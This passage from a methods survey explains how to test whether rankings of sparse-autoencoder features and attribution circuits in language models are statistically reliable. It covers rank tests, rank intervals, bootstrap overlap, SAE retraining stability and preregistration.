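The standard error of a difference is 2.8 points, so neighbours in the ranking need a gap of about 5.5 points for their order to be trusted. A leads B by 8, so A's first place is secure. B leads C by only 2, so the order test stops at that pair. The top three pass as a set because all six comparisons of A, B and C with D and E have p-values below 0.02, but the top two don't, because C might belong in place of B.

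Goldwasser and Hooker also estimate how many samples it would take to rank two features with close scores. If each completion either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and the rates are near 50%, a standard error of 2 points takes 625 completions per feature. If the true gap between B and C is 2 points, their formula gives about 4,800 completions for each, and the pair would still pass the test only about half the time. Sampling until the pair passes would make a false pass more likely, because each extra look is another chance of one. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this either by using a stricter test that allows repeated looks or by discarding the old samples for a pair that fails.

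The tests were tried on SHAP scores for neural networks trained on five ordinary datasets. The scores were recomputed 50 times for each of 30 inputs per dataset, and the error rate never exceeded α. But the tests often verified very little. On German credit records at α = 0.05, they couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, object that real scores are rarely normal or independent. Dependence makes the test merely cautious when the same prompts raise or lower both scores, because the difference between the scores is then less noisy than the formula assumes. It makes the test too lenient when prompts that raise one score lower the other. Running the test on the difference between the two scores on each prompt avoids this problem.

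### Rank intervals

Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, make such paired comparisons and use them to give every feature a range of possible ranks. They test each pair of features in both directions and correct for the number of tests with Holm's procedure. Holm's procedure starts with the Bonferroni threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it slightly after each test that passes. If u features are significantly better than a given feature and v are significantly worse, then out of p features

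best possible rank = 1 + u, worst possible rank = p − v

The probability that every interval contains its feature's true rank is at least 1 − α, so researchers can choose which features to discuss after seeing the results.

In the example, eight of the 20 one-sided tests pass, giving the intervals in the table. To be confident of including the true top two, a team would have to keep every feature whose interval reaches second place, which means A, B and C. Keeping a larger set is often more useful than learning that a set of exactly two has failed the test.

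The table also shows that features can fall into clear tiers when their exact order is uncertain. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) recommends reading a ranking in tiers, and warns against simply checking whether two features' separate intervals overlap, because each feature may reach its extreme value under different conditions. One feature can therefore rank above the other under every set of conditions even though their intervals overlap.

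Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals are wider than they need to be. In most simulations they contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, although the target was 90%. A simpler method, which resamples the data and takes the middle 90% of each feature's ranks, failed to reach the target in some conditions.

The number of comparisons also grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Ranking 100 features takes 9,900 one-sided tests, and the comparison with the smallest p-value needs a lead of at least 4.4 standard errors to be significant. Ranking 2 million features would take 4 trillion tests and raise that threshold to 7.6 standard errors. In one dataset with 118 features, 31 had scores of exactly zero and shared an interval covering the bottom 31 ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest removing irrelevant features first, which for an SAE would mean removing nearly all of them.

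### Which noise a guarantee covers

Goldwasser and Hooker's SHAP experiments deal with noise in the calculation. SHAP averages over random subsets of the inputs, and with enough subsets the standard errors shrink until the tests can separate any two features that aren't exactly tied. Sampling more completions from a steered model does the same for steering effects. Gradient attribution on a fixed set of completions has essentially no noise of this kind, so running it again gives the same ranking, but this doesn't show that the ranking would hold on new prompts.

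In Neuhof and Benjamini's method, the source of noise that the ranking intervals account for depends on what each row of the data represents. Each row is usually a case to be explained, but in one experiment each row came from a separately trained model, so the intervals measured how much the ranking might change with new training data. For a ranking meant to hold across behaviours, each row should be a behaviour.

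Variation between behaviours makes it hard to compare even two methods on five behaviours, and more compute can't remove it. Ordering a whole list of features is harder still. With 100 features and five behaviours, a paired t-test would reach Holm's first threshold only if one feature's average lead over another were more than 12 times the standard deviation of that lead across behaviours. With 14 behaviours, the average lead would have to be nearly twice the standard deviation, which is demanding but possible for the strongest features. A study of five behaviours can therefore rank features for each behaviour separately, but it can't establish much of an order that holds across behaviours.

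### Leaving close calls undecided

The cutoff at the top k is usually the least reliable part of a ranking. In the earlier example of 2 million useless features with normal errors, the 100th and 101st scores differ by about 0.002 standard errors on average, while Goldwasser and Hooker's test requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Real effects would spread out the highest scores, but probably not enough to make the last few places in the top k reliable.

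Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied a similar cut inside the SAE. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score at each token, keeps the k highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. Li removed one feature at one layer and checked which features the SAE at the next layer then kept. In five public pairs of SAEs, the removal changed the set of kept features in 74% to 89% of cases, partly because some features had been just below the cutoff.

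A gradient can predict the new scores, but it makes errors. If v is the change to the activation, e is the vector the SAE uses to compute a feature's score, and L limits how fast the model's slope can change along v, the error in that feature's predicted score is at most

ε = ‖e‖ × L × ‖v‖² / 2

A feature's margin is its distance from the cutoff. Li trusts a prediction about which side of the cutoff a feature falls on only if the feature's predicted margin is larger than its own ε plus the largest ε on the other side. Li leaves the other predictions undecided. Li also excluded interventions above a certain size, where the gradient estimate becomes unreliable.

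Across three intervention sizes, the rule accepted 59% to 87% of the predictions, depending on the SAE. None of the 668,393,327 accepted predictions was wrong, but many were easy cases because most features are far below the cutoff. The rule accepted only 32% to 57% of the predictions that a feature was in the top k. When Li removed several features at once, the rule accepted at most 7% of all predictions. The result is also empirical, because Li estimated L from three points and its true value could be higher.

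Li's rule concerns which features an SAE keeps active, but researchers could apply the same approach to a ranking of features by how much they cause a behaviour. They would mark each feature as in the top k, outside it or undecided, and use the undecided group to choose what to measure next. Finding the error bound is difficult because standard errors cover only random noise. Researchers would also need exact interventions on some features to learn how far off the gradient estimates can be.

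Identifying the top k more accurately doesn't always lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement. Predictions that updated the set of active features had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for predictions that kept the old set and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that entered and left the set had large calculated effects, but in the model these were largely cancelled by a change in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

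### The best features and the best set

Even a perfect ranking of individual features may not give the best set for steering. Suppose two near-duplicate features each change a behaviour by 10 points but together change it by only 11, and a third, unrelated feature changes it by 6. The duplicates rank first and second, but combining either one with the third feature would change the behaviour by about 16 points.

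Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked features in Gemma-2-2B by scores such as the difference in mean activation, and steered the model with the top 100. Then they kept the top 50, drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets worked better than the top 100.

That is weaker evidence against the ranking than it sounds. The share of random sets that the strict set beats is more informative. If the features between ranks 50 and 150 were all equally useful, the strict set would beat about half of the random sets by chance, so a share near half means the order there hardly matters. If the strict set beats nearly all of them, the order is useful. The highest of 32 scores is also inflated, so a team that wants to use the best random set should test it again on new prompts.

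Liu and colleagues think the ranking misses useful features because SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, some of which get low scores. They therefore fill part of the set with features whose directions are close to those of the highest-ranked ones, and give these neighbours less weight. This raised the steering success rate in all 24 comparisons across two models, three tasks and four scoring methods, with a median gain of 1.2 percentage points. The gains are too consistent to be luck on these tasks, so similarity probably adds some information that the scores miss. But most of the gains are small, and three tasks are few to generalise from. The gains also don't show that the added features are individually ranked too low, since a feature can improve a set without having a large effect by itself.

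## How far rankings move when the data or the analysis changes

Formal guarantees for ranks cover one kind of noise under one fixed analysis procedure. A cruder check is to change the prompts, the analysis settings or the SAE itself, then recompute the ranking and see how much of it stays the same. Studies from 2026 have tried all three kinds of change.

Most of the studies that changed prompts or settings looked at circuits. A circuit is the part of a model that supposedly carries out a task, usually described as a set of connections between attention heads and other components. To find one, researchers typically score every connection by attribution on each prompt, average the scores over prompts, keep the highest-scoring connections, and remove any that lead nowhere. Lists of SAE features are also made by averaging scores and cutting the ranking at a threshold, so the same things can go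 wrong with them, though the exact figures may differ.

### Overlap and the bootstrap

The usual measure of agreement between two lists is their Jaccard overlap, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of 100 features that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. To reach 0.8, they would have to share 89.

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate optimism and to see how easily such a list changes. Suppose four pairs of completions give these attribution scores, and the researchers keep the top two features.

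| Feature | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The original list is A and B. For each bootstrap sample, the researchers draw four pairs at random from the original four, with repeats allowed, and recompute the averages. B is on the list only because of pair 4. A sample misses that pair with probability (3/4)⁴, or 32%, and C then replaces B. The lists {A, B} and {A, C} share one of three features, so their overlap is 1/3. Two bootstrap lists differ 43% of the time, so their average overlap is 0.57 + 0.43 × 1/3 = 0.71.

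Reporting how often each feature makes the list is more informative. A is always on it, B is on it 68% of the time and C 32%, so only the second place is in doubt. This takes almost no compute, because researchers can store the scores for each pair and average them again without rerunning the model. As with BBC-CV, a claim about behaviours in general requires resampling whole behaviours.

Overlap can mislead when the lists have different lengths, because a short list has a low overlap score with a long one even if the long one contains it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger. For circuits found with different random seeds on a name-completion task, the median overlap was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93, so the circuits were mostly nested.

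Two rankings can also agree by chance. Two random lists of k items out of N have an expected Jaccard overlap of about k/(2N − k), which is negligible for 100 features out of 2 million but 0.33 for 50 out of 100. Tie-breaking can also create agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, chose the top ten attention heads in a dense and a sparse version of the same model. The two sets overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random.

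### How much circuits move

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured exact effects by replacing the activation on one connection of GPT-2 at a time and rerunning the model. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect was about half its mean. For gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

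An average can still be useful with variation of this size. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean when averaging over 100 prompts and 17% when averaging over 35. Connections that score far above the cutoff will stay on the list. Those within 10% or 20% of the cutoff will move on and off it with a different sample of prompts, and they may make up a large part of the list.

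They then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of three models and three tasks. The average overlap was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.790, and paraphrases gave 0.799. This is strange because new prompts should change a circuit at least as much as resampling the old ones does. The paraphrasing figure leaves out one of the three tasks, which might explain part of the difference.

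The circuits varied more when the analysis changed. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings of the gradient method on a small Llama model and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on a task that involves comparing years and 0.071 on name completion. These circuits were tiny. The 0.071 comes from circuits of six and nine connections that had one in common, and all seven name-completion circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Poor explanations can be expected to differ from one another, so the result for years is more troubling. The two circuits behind the 0.086 had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, but each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts.

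Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, already reports the average overlap routinely, but from three resamples. The 0.8 threshold is much stricter for short lists. Two lists of six that differ in one item share five of seven distinct items, an overlap of 0.71, so they fail. Two lists of 100 can differ in 11 items and still pass. The measure also treats all connections as equally important, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, so a circuit could fail because its minor connections change even if its main ones stay the same.

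Some of this instability comes from the estimator and can be reduced. A common method takes the gradient gₖ at several points on the way from an altered prompt to the original one, averages these gradients, and multiplies by the total change in activation. That is accurate only if the activation a changes at a steady rate along the way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each gradient by the change over its own step:

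score = Σ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Across samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the older method.

A better estimator won't help if the model uses different circuits for different prompts. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 for each prompt in a grammar task. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. An average over all the prompts may describe neither group well. The bootstrap could easily miss this, since every large resample contains about the same mixture of templates.

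### 15,840 analyses of one task

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts who studied the same model with the same tool, but chose different reasonable settings, would file the same explanation. Using GPT-2 on a name-completion task, Mahale crossed the options for seven analysis choices, including how to score connections, how to ablate them and which metric to use. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the plan in advance. After one scoring option crashed, 15,840 analyses remained, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

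A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, for example that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers. If n_c of the N analyses lead to statement c, the chance that two different analyses disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This came to 73.2%. The two most common statements contradicted each other: 41.1% of analyses attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and 28.5% attributed it to a few in late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

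Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 connections, and slightly more than a third had at least 5,000. The overlap between a small circuit and a large one can't exceed 0.2%, and such pairs make up almost a quarter of all comparisons. Among circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size, so the search finds something that random selection doesn't. A large random circuit touches every component and therefore always produces the same statement, which is the only reason random circuits seemed steadier than the real ones when Mahale pooled all sizes.

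For a team that fixes the length of its list, the 27.5% figure is a better guide than the 73.2%. But 27.5% is still a lot of disagreement on a question as coarse as whether the behaviour depends on early, middle or late layers.

Standardising the evaluation metric reduced overall disagreement more than standardising any other choice, bringing it to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which here determined the prompt sample, reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points. A team that bootstraps its prompts but tries only one set of analysis choices could therefore miss most of the variation.

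The exact percentages depend on which analyses the grid included. The rule for choosing a circuit's size excluded 0.3% of analyses under one metric and 78% under another, so just over half of the remaining analyses used the same metric. Every setting has been published somewhere, but a careful analyst might not defend every combination.

### Different circuits, same computation

A low overlap may also be harmless. If a model has two redundant pathways, a method that prunes connections one by one may keep either, and a tiny change in the data can determine which. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and ran the search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

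The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but this may not mean that the model handles the two differently, because connections found for only one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The tests distinguished the two rules in all six models.

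Mahale answers this objection by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but circuits that are each right about half the time would agree on about half the prompts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but these circuits' agreement score was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

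The answer is less conclusive than it looks. The least accurate circuits were right about 51% of the time, and circuits that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to agree. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a small number of errors. Two circuits could share a mechanism and still make different rare errors, because ablating the rest of the model may damage each one differently.

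Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method fixed, while most of the variation in Mahale's grid came from the method. New inputs may mostly produce harmless substitutions, while new methods may find circuits that really differ.

Low overlap between two feature rankings is a reason to test both lists by intervention on the same held-out prompts. If both lists change the behaviour equally when used for steering, a researcher who only wants to steer can use either one. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend running the search several times and keeping only what most runs select, which would work just as well for features.

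### Retraining the SAE

Unlike a model's connections, SAE features can change when the SAE is retrained, because an SAE trained from a different random seed learns a different set of directions. Researchers usually count a feature as recurring if the new SAE has a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Two random directions in GPT-2 typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

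Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. Removing unstable features changed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their firing less often. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions within it seem to differ between runs.

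There is no standard recurrence rate, because it depends on how the SAE was built:

- In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match across seeds in an SAE with 512 features, but only 54.5% in one with 32,768.
- Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of features recurred in all three of their runs when the SAE allowed 64 active features per token, 56% when it allowed 128, and 3% when it allowed 256.
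- Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although even the smallest of these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full one. Good reconstruction is therefore no sign that the features would recur.

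These are averages over whole SAEs, and the top-ranked features can match across runs much less often. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

The researchers traced this to a few tokens with enormous activations, nearly all along one direction. An SAE can represent that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Different training runs find different combinations. Ablating one of these features breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature looks important although it is an accident of training. When they removed only the components that were supposed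 to cancel, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models.

This affects only about 1% of features, which may be why Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable features in a random sample mattered most. The problem is also easy to fix by excluding features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. When Delisle and Tan did this, between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. In two Gemma models, where that direction was less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred without the fix. A score like OpenAI's, which subtracts the attribution for a second completion, might also avoid the problem because damage to all text should affect both completions, but this would need testing.

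Even features that match may have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ablated features from image-model SAEs and, separately, their closest matches from another run. A pair passed if the two ablations' effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions.

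Part of the reason is that two features can point the same way but fire in different places. Let c be the cosine between the two directions, ρ the cosine between their activations across tokens, and r the ratio of the sizes of those activations. At the layer where the ablation happens, the squared difference between the two removed parts, relative to the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

For given c and ρ, this is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². The same test at this layer allows at most 0.25, so cρ must be at least 0.87. Two features that barely meet the usual matching threshold of 0.7 would fail even if they fired on exactly the same tokens. Li found that this calculation predicted the result at the model's output for about 99% of pairs. The formula applies to any SAE, but nobody has shown that the pass rates are similar for language models.

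Teams rarely have the compute to retrain an SAE several times. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would recur when the SAE was retrained, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

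How much retraining matters depends on the claim. If steering with a feature makes a model less misaligned, that result holds whether or not another SAE contains the feature. But a claim that the feature is a natural unit of the model's computation, or that the top 100 features are a complete list of causes, should still hold after the SAE is retrained.

### Stable and wrong

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Sorting features by their index numbers gives the same list on any data, with an overlap of 1, but the order contains no information about any behaviour. More reasonable methods can also be consistently wrong, for example if gradients give inaccurate estimates of the same features' effects on every prompt.

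In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make Gemma models translate. Their method selects features that are strongly active at certain points in translation prompts and whose removal shifts the model's activations in a consistent direction. They ran it in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. The same 22 features appeared in all four settings for Gemma 2. They then doubled or removed each feature on 862 new examples and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score.

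Of the 22 features that passed the selection, only one had the expected sign in all eight tests. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. Recurrence was still a useful filter, because the strongest effect among the 20 features that appeared in the first setting but not in all four was a gain of 0.65 points.

In Gemma 3, the method also found 22 recurring features, which is a coincidence, and again one stood out. Nguyen and colleagues treat the rest as failures, which seems too harsh here because six of them had the expected sign in all eight tests, though with smaller effects. The tests aren't independent, since they use translations of the same sentences, but luck would not easily explain six such features.

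### Preregistration

A researcher who can run thousands of analyses can report the one that looks best. Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, configuration, test and threshold for success, with a date, before seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost used to limit how many versions researchers could try. Its example is an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and ranking features from a stored table of scores costs even less. Researchers may still explore, as long as they label the results as exploration.

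*Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have used it recommend it overall. It also doesn't fix a badly chosen measure. Mahale's preregistered comparison with random circuits pooled all sizes, and the direction of its result was misleading. Preregistration ensured that readers saw this result, but explaining it required an additional analysis.

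A preregistered configuration, like any other fixed beforehand, leaves every behaviour available for the test. But when there are few behaviours, losing even one as unusable can matter. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how models lose rules during training, registered its predictions together with checks that the measurements worked. It could not score some of the predictions because only one of three training runs passed a check. If a team registers five behaviours and can't produce one of them by steering, a perfect record on the other four gives a sign-test p-value of 0.06, above the usual 5% threshold. It would be wise to register one or two spare behaviours and the rule for using them.

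A team that can't justify a single configuration can register a grid of them and report the share in which a given feature ranks in the top k. This takes more compute but doesn't require testing more behaviours.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a fuller procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on models they have not examined. They then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls. Finally, they test whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without changing any settings.

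Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks. The prediction distinguished cases in 300 fresh models with an AUROC of 0.97, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Rejecting so many is a good sign, since a procedure that accepts every hypothesis would be useless. But finding 300 behaviours is harder than training 300 small networks. Testing 15 hypotheses with a sign test and a Bonferroni correction would take at least nine behaviours, even if the true hypothesis succeeded on all of them. Splitting five behaviours between the first and last stages would leave two or three for each, and three successes out of three happen by chance one time in eight.

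The procedure is much easier to carry out for a claim about a single behaviour, because prompts then take the place of Bugaud's models. A team can usually write 300 new prompts and hold back some topics or templates for the last stage.
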